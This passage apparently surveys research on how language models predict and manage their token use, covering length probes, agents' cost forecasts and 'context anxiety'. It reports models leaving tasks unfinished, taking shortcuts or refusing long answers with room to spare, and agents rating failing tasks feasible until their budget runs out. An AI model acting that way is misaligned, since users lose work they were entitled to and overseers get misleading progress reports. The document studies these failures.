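Predicting a length in advance is a different task from counting words already written, and *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. Its method trains a model to write a requested number of words. Reinforcement learning rewards responses close to that number, and in an additional exercise, the model counts the words in text it has just written.

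The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained with the length reward alone, and one trained with both parts. For each version, it fitted probes to 100 responses with requested lengths of 128 to 512 words. A probe at a response's first token had to predict its eventual length, which tests planning. A probe at the last token had to recover the length the response had reached, which tests counting.

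The version trained with both parts gave the most predictable lengths in both tests. Probes at the first token found almost nothing in the shallow layers and started to succeed at about layer 10, while probes at the last token succeeded from layer 2 onwards. The model seems to have an approximate count of the text so far almost immediately, but to need more processing to predict how much text is to come. Merzouk and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, where most of the improvement in predicting remaining length came in the middle layers.

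This comparison of one model before and after training doesn't show that training improved the model's internal plan. The prompt states the number of words, so a probe at the first token can read the requested length. The original model missed its requested lengths by 31% on average, the version with the length reward by 17% and the full version by 11%. As the responses came closer to the requested length, it became a better predictor of the actual length, so the probe's accuracy would have risen even if the activations at the first token had stayed the same.

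In a side experiment that better tests whether models use such information, Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on the counting exercise. This had almost no effect on how well they kept to a requested length. One model's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and another's from 40.9 to 40.7. After reinforcement learning with the length reward, models that had practised counting scored about 4 points higher than models that had not. Being able to count therefore did little for length control on its own, but it helped once models were rewarded for keeping to the requested length.

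### The effect of the first word

A model's opening word can also affect length, though the choice of word has little to do with how much work a problem takes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three reasoning models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. These models nearly always begin their thinking with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Thinking that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" is much longer on average, even when the researchers choose the opening word and use the same problems for each.

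The opening might affect length only through the sentences that follow it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took thinking that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced the first token, kept tokens 2 to 200 unchanged, and let the model continue. The table gives accuracy and the average number of further thinking tokens on GSM8K.

| Model | First token unchanged | Replaced by "To" | Replaced by "First" |
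|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1,461; 88.6% | 419; 86.3% | 525; 86.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 1,019; 94.8% | 483; 93.7% | 347; 94.5% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 1,348; 89.0% | 683; 86.6% | 666; 85.9% |

Replacing one token 200 tokens earlier shortened the rest of the thinking by between half and three quarters and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. The opposite replacement lengthened it. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where the reduction was only 5 to 13%.

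Liu and colleagues traced the effect to a few places in the text. They compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two openings and found that 10% of positions accounted for about 69 to 82% of the total difference. They then blocked attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions, so the model could no longer use that token directly when choosing the next one. This reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51 to 96%. Blocking attention to it at every third position reduced the difference less, although it affected more of the text.

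The problem and the number of tokens written are the same for both openings, so neither difficulty nor counting can explain this. The simplest explanation is that the models learned two styles from their training text, a rambling one that opens with "Okay" and a more direct one that opens with "First", and that they keep referring back to the opening to stay in style. The opening can also affect accuracy. On MATH-500 problems, replacing a short opening with "Okay" raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 62.8% to 70.9%, but also added about 2,000 tokens.

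This bears on the probe used by Sheng and colleagues, who also probed all three models in the first-token study. The probe uses activations at the marker that opens the thinking, which the model also uses to produce its first word. If a model is more likely to open with "Okay" on some problems than on others, the probe could predict length partly by detecting which word comes next. One could test this by choosing the first word for the model and measuring how much of the probe's accuracy remains.

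### A plan, a reading of difficulty or a style

Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't shown that the model uses the length estimate. Sheng and colleagues use the word freely. The more cautious interpretation is better because no result so far requires a plan to explain it, although a plan hasn't been ruled out. If the probes detect difficulty, that would explain most of the results at the end of the prompt, and it fits the finding that the wording of a GSM8K question recovers half of the probe's improvement. Style explains the effect of the first word and possibly the rise at "Wait".

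To show that a model relies on such an estimate, researchers would have to remove it. They could erase the natural variation along the probe's direction while the model works on a problem, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model uses the estimate, its response lengths should then fit the problems less well. Both steering experiments added an artificial push instead, which shows only that the model responds to such a push.

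The probes also predict the length of what the model will write, which can differ greatly from the number of tokens it needs. In the first-token study, the 1.5B model used about 1,000 more or fewer tokens on the same problems depending on one word, with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers would learn very little about how much work those problems require from a probe that predicted both lengths perfectly. To look for an estimate of the tokens needed, they could measure that number with forced stops and fit a probe to it instead. They would still have to compare models to find out whether such an estimate concerned the model itself or only the problem.

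In their main study, Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded every response that hadn't ended by then, since its true length was unknown. For Llama, this removed less than 1% of responses on GSM8K, about 15% on MATH and between 31% and 38% on OpenThoughts. The results therefore can't show whether activations indicate that a response will exceed the limit, which is the information that would be most useful to a model under a training cutoff. The discarded responses could have been used to test a simpler probe that predicts only whether a response will finish in time.

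None of these studies compares the same model before and after training under a token limit, so they can't show whether cutoffs create the signal or strengthen it. The distilled Qwen models learned to reason by imitating text, without reinforcement learning of their own, and their output lengths were still predictable from the prompt. This suggests that cutoffs aren't necessary for the signal, but the models may have inherited habits from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained under a limit. DeepScaleR was trained by reinforcement learning with a rising limit. Its signal was no clearer than Qwen3-0.6B's on shorter solutions and much weaker on longer ones, but these models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

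A direct test would train two copies of one distilled model for equally long, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with a limit it rarely reaches, then probe both copies and the original. Training under a strict limit makes responses shorter and more alike, which lowers a probe's error in tokens even if the activations contain nothing new. Researchers would therefore have to compare each probe's error with the error from always guessing that model's median length, and with the spread among repeated responses to the same prompt, as Merzouk and colleagues did for Llama. They could also check whether the model had learned the limit from cutoffs. If it had, training with the 8,000-token limit should improve predictions of whether a response will pass 8,000 tokens by more than it improves predictions of whether a response will pass 4,000.

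## How well models forecast their own token use

Merzouk and colleagues fitted a probe to a model's activations to estimate length. A simpler method is to ask the model how many tokens it will use before it starts a task, then compare its estimate with the actual count. Researchers have mostly tried this with agents, which use tools over many turns and can be expensive to run.

### Ranking, size and feasibility

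A model may forecast the relative size of tasks well and their absolute size badly, or the reverse. Suppose three coding tasks will take a model 100,000, 400,000 and 2 million tokens. If it forecasts 20,000, 80,000 and 400,000, it ranks the tasks perfectly, but each forecast is a fifth of the actual number. If it forecasts 800,000 for each, it gets the average about right but can't tell the tasks apart. Ranking is enough for deciding which jobs a person should approve first, but setting a budget also requires the right size.

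A model can have both skills and still not recognize that it can't finish a task. It might correctly forecast that it will use 2 million tokens but not that it will fail. Researchers test this separate skill by asking the model whether the task is feasible and comparing its answer with how the run ends.

All three skills concern work the model has not yet done. In *Lost in Context* (2026), by contrast, a model counts the tokens in a finished solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

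### Why agents are harder to forecast than single answers

When a model answers a single question, the only thing to forecast is its own text. An agent makes a series of calls to the model, and each call processes the whole conversation so far, including everything the tools have returned. If call $k$ has an input of $L_k$ tokens and an output of $o_k$, a run of $K$ calls uses

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k + o_k)$$

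Any text that enters the conversation counts again in every later call. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds its forecasting method on this fact. If $n$ calls remain, $g$ extra tokens of context add $n \times g$ tokens to the total. Opening a 10,000-token file adds 200,000 input tokens if the agent has 20 calls to go, and 50,000 if it has 5. Input made up 99% of the tokens GPT-5.4 used when it worked on real software bugs.

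When a model runs a test, its token use depends partly on how long the test's output is and whether a failure forces another round of debugging. A forecast made at the start therefore has to predict the environment's behavior as well as the model's. Chance also affects token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models four times on the same coding tasks. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Even a perfect forecast of a model's typical use would therefore miss many individual runs.

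In single-answer training, a token limit counts only the tokens the model writes. Forecasts of output tokens are therefore more relevant to what cutoffs teach than forecasts of an agent's total token use.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Bai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real bug report with its code repository and tests. Before attempting a fix, the agent could look through the repository and run existing tests. It then forecast, stage by stage, the input and output tokens it would use for the whole job. Each model made three forecasts per task.

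The measure was the Pearson correlation between forecast and actual token use, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The highest correlations were 0.39 for output tokens, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.38 for input tokens, from Kimi-K2, although the other models predicted input use less well than output use. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks, so the models could distinguish tasks that used many tokens from those that used few to some extent, but not reliably.

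The models were worse at predicting how many tokens they would use. All eight usually forecast too few, especially for input, where the forecasts stayed low even as actual use rose into the millions. One would expect this error from an agent that adds up the files it will read but forgets that each later call reads them again, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

The prompt also contained one worked example, in which an agent explores a repository and forecasts 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Without the example, most models didn't reliably follow the instruction to produce an estimate, so Bai and colleagues could report results for only two. Their correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.21, and both models underestimated even more than they had with the example. The example's numbers therefore can't have caused the low forecasts.

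It's more surprising that the example improved the ranking, since one example can't show which of 500 other tasks will use the most tokens. The example probably showed the models how to build an estimate from files, test runs and rounds of debugging. If so, a model's stated forecast depends heavily on the prompt, and a model that forecasts poorly may still have the relevant information.

For comparison, professional developers estimated how long each bug would take a person to fix, and their ratings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32 with the agents' token use. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Pearson correlations on the same data, so the models may have ranked the tasks no better than a rough label of difficulty would, even after inspecting the code.

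Using more tokens to forecast didn't clearly improve the forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as many tokens on forecasting as on the task, but their forecasts were still worse than those of Sonnet 4.5, which used about a third as many tokens on forecasting as on the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many, and its forecasts correlated moderately with its actual token use.

In the same runs, all eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed. The increase was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize an unsolvable task and stop. However, an agent that suspects it will fail may carry on anyway because its instructions are to fix the bug, so one has to ask it directly to find out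 what it expects.

### Forecasts partway through

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the same model to give a lower and an upper bound on how much more budget it would need, or to declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the recording, answering them used none of the budget and could not change the run.

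Three of the tasks had budgets in tokens or turns: bug fixing from SWE-bench, questions that require searching documents (Search-R1), and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each cell in the table gives three percentages. The first is the share of tasks the model solved. The second is its F1 score for recognizing failure, which is high only if the model outputs "impossible" on most of the runs that fail and rarely on the others. The third is the share of interval estimates in successful runs that contained the true remaining amount.

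| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9; 48.8; 30.3 | 75.8; 5.6; 23.1 | 56.2; 16.0; 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8; 23.4; 22.3 | 71.1; 0.0; 36.5 | 51.6; 33.9; 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8; 52.0; 23.2 | 53.9; 0.0; 20.7 | 39.1; 79.9; 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8; 21.2; 44.3 | 68.0; 0.0; 21.4 | 35.2; 32.8; 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3; 32.8; 6.5 | 35.2; 30.9; 0.0 | 7.0; 20.4; 10.8 |

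No model is best at estimating both size and feasibility on any of these tasks. Gemini recognized failure in Sokoban far better than the others, yet its intervals almost always missed. GPT-5.2 had the best intervals on SWE-bench but the worst score for recognizing failure. This is good evidence that estimating size and judging feasibility are separate skills, and that neither is closely tied to performance on the task. The zeros on Search-R1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because those three models usually finished in two to four turns and had few chances to notice a failure.

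For every model on every task, the true remaining amount was above the predicted interval more often than below it. The optimism that Bai and colleagues found at the start therefore persists during the work. Weaker models were more optimistic.

Seeing more of the run didn't always improve the models' judgements. Gemini's judgements of feasibility in Sokoban were much better over all turns than at the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench got worse. A fourth task, running a warehouse, had budgets for money, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates on this task with a simple extrapolation from use so far. The models usually did better on storage space, but the extrapolation was often just as good on money.

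In runs that went on to fail, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Their estimates changed sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. By then a model hardly needs to forecast, because it is already clear that little budget is left and the problem is still unsolved.

Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are probably this large because a single "impossible" is enough to stop a run. If a model has a one-in-five chance of answering "impossible" at each turn, independently of its other answers, about two thirds of runs will have stopped after five turns, even though most answers at every turn are "feasible". The models gave this answer less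 often in successful runs, in 2% to 7% of their estimates. The estimates are therefore a usable but noisy signal of failure, and 42% to 63% of failed runs never included an "impossible".

### An outside forecaster

TokenCast, the method from Ouyang and colleagues, forecasts token use with decision-tree models trained on records of earlier runs, rather than by asking the agent. The models' inputs include the length of the request, the size of recent tool results and the number of calls without progress. The researchers collected 11,712 runs by six agents on 240 tasks. For comparison, they asked each agent for its own median forecast and for the 5th and 95th percentiles, which should form a 90% interval.

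On 48 tasks with many repeated runs, they counted how often the actual token use fell inside that interval:

| When | TokenCast, coverage and average width | Agent itself, coverage and average width |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 82.0%; 752,500 tokens | 52.7%; 354,300 tokens |
| After a completed call | 91.2%; 379,100 tokens | 77.0%; 232,000 tokens |

These percentages measure how often the outcome fell inside the forecast interval. A well-calibrated forecaster would score 90%, and a uselessly wide interval could score 100%. When the agents forecast before the run, their intervals were too narrow and missed nearly half of the outcomes instead of a tenth. But Ouyang and colleagues had adjusted TokenCast's intervals on a separate set of runs and left the agents' intervals unchanged. A similar adjustment would have widened the agents' intervals and closed part of the gap with TokenCast.

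The single-number forecasts allow a fairer comparison. Each cell in the next table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens, first for always guessing the median of earlier runs, then for the agent, and then for TokenCast.

| Agent | Before the run | After a completed call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179; 152; 144 | 130; 126; 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171; 139; 151 | 133; 122; 89 |
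| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193; 164; 158 | 151; 132; 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232; 195; 213 | 177; 158; 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284; 221; 192 | 198; 173; 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302; 265; 272 | 218; 214; 152 |

Before the run, the agents forecast about as well as TokenCast, coming closer in 13 of 24 cases across the study's four sets of tasks. During the run, TokenCast was far more accurate. The agents could see the record of the run but made little use of it. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts had 12% to 22% less error than the median guess at the start, but only 2% to 13% less after completed calls.

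Unlike the agents, TokenCast could learn from hundreds of finished runs by the same agent. Much of what it learned was specific to those tasks. On a new type of task, its error was 1.31 times that of the agent's own forecast at the start of a call and 1.47 times after completed calls. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, the ratios fell to 0.82 and 0.85. An agent's general sense of how many tokens a task needs therefore carries over to new work better than statistics from other tasks, but statistics from a small number of relevant tasks are more accurate.

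Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets to test whether the forecasts could save tokens. Stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget, and just as many runs were completed, meaning that the replay reached the last recorded step. GPT-5.4 had fixed the bug in roughly 40% of its runs, so many completed runs were failures, and the saving doesn't show that the agent would solve as many problems with fewer tokens.

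### Estimates of elapsed time

Elapsed time depends on token use, but also on how fast the hardware generates text and how long the tools take. Agents' errors in forecasting time tend to go the other way. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex usually overestimate how long a job will take. On one set of programming tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the task. Claude's runs happened to average 85 minutes, which made its habitual guess look well calibrated on average. Codex's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its guesses were about four times too long.

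Agents find it easier to judge how long a task took after finishing it, but mostly because the session record contains many timestamps. When experimenters removed the timestamps, the agents' errors doubled. Here too, the agents could still rank tasks roughly by duration even when their estimates were inaccurate, but they could have done so from transcript length alone, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the true time.

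### Which skill a cutoff could teach

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on example estimates for Sokoban, which raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn the format. But the model may have just learned to answer "impossible" almost every time. Doing so could score 90% if the runs in this experiment failed nearly as often as those of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that failed 93% of its Sokoban puzzles. Consistent with this explanation, longer fine-tuning made the model less likely to call a run feasible.

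Training the model to predict the number of tokens was harder. The share of its intervals that contained the true number rose from 10.5% to 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the middle of the interval was typically off by 28%. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed, as the model either answered "impossible" every time or produced invalid output. In a wider set of experiments, models trained to estimate on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another.

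That training rewarded the estimates themselves, which a cutoff doesn't do. A fixed limit treats all correct answers that fit within it alike, so it does little to teach a model to rank problems by how many tokens they need or to estimate the number accurately. Cutoffs could most plausibly teach the narrower skill of judging whether an approach will fit within the usual limit.

Even this falls short of knowing that a task can't be finished. If training counts cutoffs as failures, an attempt that stops after 500 tokens because the task looks impossible scores 0, and so does one that continues unsuccessfully to the limit. Continuing can't lower the model's score and might raise it. Some agents keep calling a task feasible until the budget is nearly gone, even when they can't finish it. Such training would favour this behaviour, but the models' developers have not published enough about their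 training to establish the cause.

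## Giving up or hurrying because tokens seem short

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens they will use, but some models make the opposite mistake. They give up or take shortcuts as if they were about to run out of tokens, when they have plenty left. This behaviour is informally known as context anxiety. The model may be acting on a mistaken estimate of its own limits.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its window

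The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes how the company redesigned its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's new model. As a session approached the end of the context window, Sonnet 4.5 summarized its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't prevent this, so Cognition added a second one at the end.

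Cognition then tried enabling a window of 1 million tokens while capping actual use at 200,000, and the model behaved normally. This result is informative because the change raised the limit the model could expect without giving it more room. Sonnet 4.5 receives the size of its window from Anthropic's software, so after 180,000 tokens it would presumably have read that 820,000 remained instead of 20,000. That number would have been misleading too, given Cognition's cap, but it would have given the model no reason to hurry.

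The account contains no measurements, however, and Cognition was changing other parts of Devin at the same time. Cognition also reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is hard to explain, because Sonnet 4.5 gets an update on its remaining tokens after each tool call, and an out-of-date count would be too high.

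Sonnet 4.5 also ran more tools in parallel early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition takes this as a sign that Anthropic trained the model to anticipate how much output its tool calls will produce. A simpler rule, such as being careful when few tokens remain, would have the same effect. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published on the same day, describes the model as tracking its available tokens throughout a conversation but doesn't explain how it learned to do so.

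### Refusing to write out a long answer

*Lost in Context*, an MIT paper presented at ICML 2026, measured the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 127 for 7 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. Six models had to write out each move on its own line.

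The team ran 270 problems, 30 for each size from 2 to 12 disks except 9 and 11. The paper gives this total correctly but also describes 30 problems for every size in that range, which would make 330. Six models with 270 problems each should produce 1,620 attempts, and 1,585 remained after technical errors. The paper's table of accuracy by puzzle size is only a rough guide, because it contains values such as 0.98, which no number of successes out of 30 can produce.

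A judge model read each attempt's reasoning and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. If a model abandoned a problem with such a remark, the study attributed the failure to anxiety. It attributed other failures to lack of capability. The last two columns of the table use the paper's estimates of about 25 tokens per move for Claude and 13 for the other models.

| Model | Failures attributed to anxiety | Tokens for a 12-disk answer | Output limit |
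|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 53,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 53,000 | 65,536 |

The 12-disk problems do not fit well within the models' limits, although the paper states that every problem does. The two Claude models could not have written out the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning. By the accuracy table, 12-disk problems make up about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures, and the model refused nearly all the hardest problems. Almost half of the failures that the study attributes to the model's anxiety may therefore have been correct judgements that the answer would not fit. Refusing a 10-disk problem is a mistake, because the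 answer takes Claude only about 26,000 tokens.

The lower percentages may be mostly noise. The team compared a panel of six judge models with human readers on 50 attempts. The panel flagged 21% of the attempts in which the humans found no such remark and missed 20% of those in which they found one. False alarms could therefore account for all the failures attributed to anxiety in Gemini, Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, but not for the high rates in Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1.

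The judge is also told to count remarks that a full answer would be impractical, not just impossible. A model that sees no point in listing 1,023 moves is therefore counted the same way as one that expects to run out of tokens.

### Token estimates made after the answer

In *Lost in Context*, models overestimated the tokens in their answers by about 24% in attempts that the judge flagged for such remarks, and underestimated them by 19% in the other attempts. The paper concludes that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a problem will take.

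These estimates came too late to support that conclusion. The team showed each model its finished solution and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. Giving up could therefore have caused the error. For example, a model that wrote 50 of 1,023 moves and added that the pattern continues might later count some of the moves it left out, and so overestimate the length of its answer.

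The comparison also pools models with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and the paper reports no adjustment for the model or the number of disks. In a better test, researchers would ask the models for their estimates before the attempt, then tell some of them the correct number of tokens per move. If overestimating makes models give up, the ones told the correct number should persist.

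After adjusting for model and puzzle size, the team found that flagged attempts were right 15.3 percentage points less often than others. Part of this gap is true by definition, since an attempt that abandons the list can't be right. A model that has gone wrong might also remark on length because it has already written so much.

Among correct answers, flagged attempts were about 54% longer than unflagged ones. The team interprets this as a loss of efficiency, but a longer attempt also has more room for such a remark. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, flagged correct answers were shorter than unflagged ones, although the paper describes the two results as similar. Remarks about length would have been clearly unfounded on this task, because the prompt asked for one short line per move and the largest grid needed only 24 moves.

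### Training a model on reasoning without such remarks

The team also tried to train the behaviour away. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the reasoning from correct solutions that contained no remarks about length. These solutions came from the model itself and from stronger models, and all were for puzzles with an even number of disks. The team also trained a control model on the same number of correct solutions without this filter. The table shows accuracy on puzzles that neither model had trained on.

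| Test | Before | Trained without such remarks | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, 7 × 7 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The training clearly reduced the remarks. The share of flagged attempts fell from 28% to 12% with 5 disks and from 63% to 34% with 7. A 7-disk answer takes only about 1,650 tokens, so a model that gives up because of length is wrong.

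Accuracy with 7 disks, however, rose only from one problem in 30 to two. Many attempts that no longer mentioned length still failed, so at this size the remarks seem to have accompanied failure more often than they caused it. The large gain on the 5 × 5 grid, from one problem to nine, is also weak evidence about context anxiety, because the control model solved seven. The best evidence for the team's view is the control's drop with 5 disks, from 23 problems solved to 14. A model may learn to give up from solutions that mention length, even though those solutions are complete and correct.

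### Reasoning that shrinks on the hardest puzzles

A dispute over similar behaviour began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, including the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models thought longer as the puzzles got larger, but near the size where accuracy fell to zero, their thinking became shorter, although most attempts were still far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

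The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit on how well they can use more computation. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help them solve larger puzzles.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were choosing to shorten their answers. He cites a replication in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." He also concedes that the token limit can't explain the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, yet most models failed before 9 disks. He suggests that the models may be poorly calibrated about their own limits.

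Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models know the algorithm, a textbook example, but not that they can carry it out over thousands of moves without a mistake. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors. The reply's main claim is still worth testing, especially since *Lost in Context* makes a similar one.

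In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the errors come early. With 10 disks, the first wrong move usually occurs within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves, and with 8 disks, around move 40 of 255. Running out of tokens therefore didn't cause the failures, but the models could still have made careless mistakes because they were hurrying through a list they expected to be long.

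The results on another puzzle, River Crossing, are harder to explain by hurrying. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Lawsen correctly objected that some of the larger versions have no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew them. But the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves and there was no need to abbreviate it.

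Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only the next few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Its average number of tokens per request also fell at that point, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model implicitly recognized the task as infeasible. A more ordinary explanation is that runs ended at the first mistake, so the averages for the hardest puzzles came mostly from opening moves, which may take less thought.

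Gemini sometimes used many tokens on puzzles it couldn't solve. In River Crossing, it used the most tokens on the versions it failed most often. It also easily solved versions with 100 pairs and a larger boat, which take up to 200 moves, so a long answer alone did not make it give up. When two copies of the model worked together on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, they kept using many tokens while moving disks back and forth without reaching a solution.

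Lawsen is probably right that models sometimes abbreviate by choice, because they write that they are. But abbreviation can't be the main reason for the failures, since they persist when the answers are short. The shrinking reasoning doesn't require models to estimate tokens. Shojaee and colleagues observed that Claude often fixed on an early wrong solution in failed attempts, and a model that does this may stop looking for another.

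### Summarizing long before the window is full

When an agent's history takes up most of its context window, the software around it usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a report from NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to compact. The models worked on machine-learning competitions and on questions about US federal finances, which require searching many documents. The budget for how much context a model could have at once ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

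The models could see how much of their token budget they had used, and were instructed to consider compacting their history only once usage reached 85%. Most waited until about then. Without the instruction, some started much earlier. With a 128,000-token budget, Kimi K3's median first compaction came at 29% of the budget instead of about 84%. With a 256,000-token budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro's came at 40% instead of 83%. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted its history with the instruction, but without it did so at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, or about 20,000 tokens.

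Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety, but it differs from the behaviour that Cognition described because the models had a usage indicator and didn't have to guess how much room was left. Early compaction can also be sensible, because relevant information is harder to find in a long history, which the model has to process again at every further step. Compacting early did seem to hurt Kimi and DeepSeek, which scored about 8 percentage points below the standard method at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above. Opus compacted very early without a comparable loss, so its behaviour may not have been a mistake.

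Another result for Opus is closer to Cognition's account. In runs with a 64,000-token budget, the software warned each model when its context was nearly full. Opus usually stopped working and answered, while the other models mostly compacted their history and carried on. The warning was accurate, but Opus could also have compacted its history and continued.

The researchers suggest that length penalties may teach models to compact early. Their example is Kimi K3, whose developers gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded the problem's token budget. But they acknowledge that they don't know how the four models were trained, so the explanation can't be extended to Opus. Whether a length penalty favours compaction also depends on which tokens it counts, because compaction shortens what the model reads but the summary adds to what it writes. If the penalty did create a habit of compacting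 early, one line in the prompt was enough to override it.

### Giving the model a countdown

If a model hurries because it misjudges how many tokens it has left, software can supply the number. Anthropic's task budgets do this with a countdown of the remaining budget, which Claude Opus 4.7 and most later Claude models can read.

The countdown can still be wrong. If a developer's own software summarizes the history, Anthropic's server loses its count of the tokens already used. In Anthropic's example, a developer whose agent has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens has to send the server the remaining figure, 83,000, or the countdown restarts from 128,000. The count can also be too low, because a new message from the user starts a fresh budget but earlier turns still count against it while they remain in the context.

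Even with an accurate countdown, a model doesn't know how many tokens a task will take. In the 12-disk puzzle, it can work out that there are 4,095 moves, but whether they fit depends on how many tokens its tokenizer uses for each. If the countdown fell by 250 over the first 10 moves, the model could calculate that the whole list would take about 102,000 tokens. Most problems have no formula for the number of steps, though, so the model would still have to estimate how much work remains.

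A countdown may also cause hurrying. Anthropic intends it to help a model finish its work in an orderly way, and Claude's thinking gets shorter as the budget runs down, so setting the budget too low can lead to hurried work. Anthropic requires a budget of at least 20,000 tokens and advises developers to first measure how many tokens their tasks use without one. Sonnet 4.5 was already receiving counts of its remaining tokens when Cognition found it hurrying. A model's response to a countdown depends on its training, as Lamb and colleagues found with an agent that ignored one. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe how it trained Claude to use these numbers.

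### Whether training cutoffs are the cause

None of these studies compares models that differ only in the token limit used during training, so they can't show whether cutoffs cause the behaviour. The incentives suggest that cutoffs explain hurrying better than they explain giving up. If training counts a cutoff as a failure, a model that rushes out an answer just before the limit may still be right, but one that stops partway through a list and remarks on its length scores no better than if it had hit the limit.

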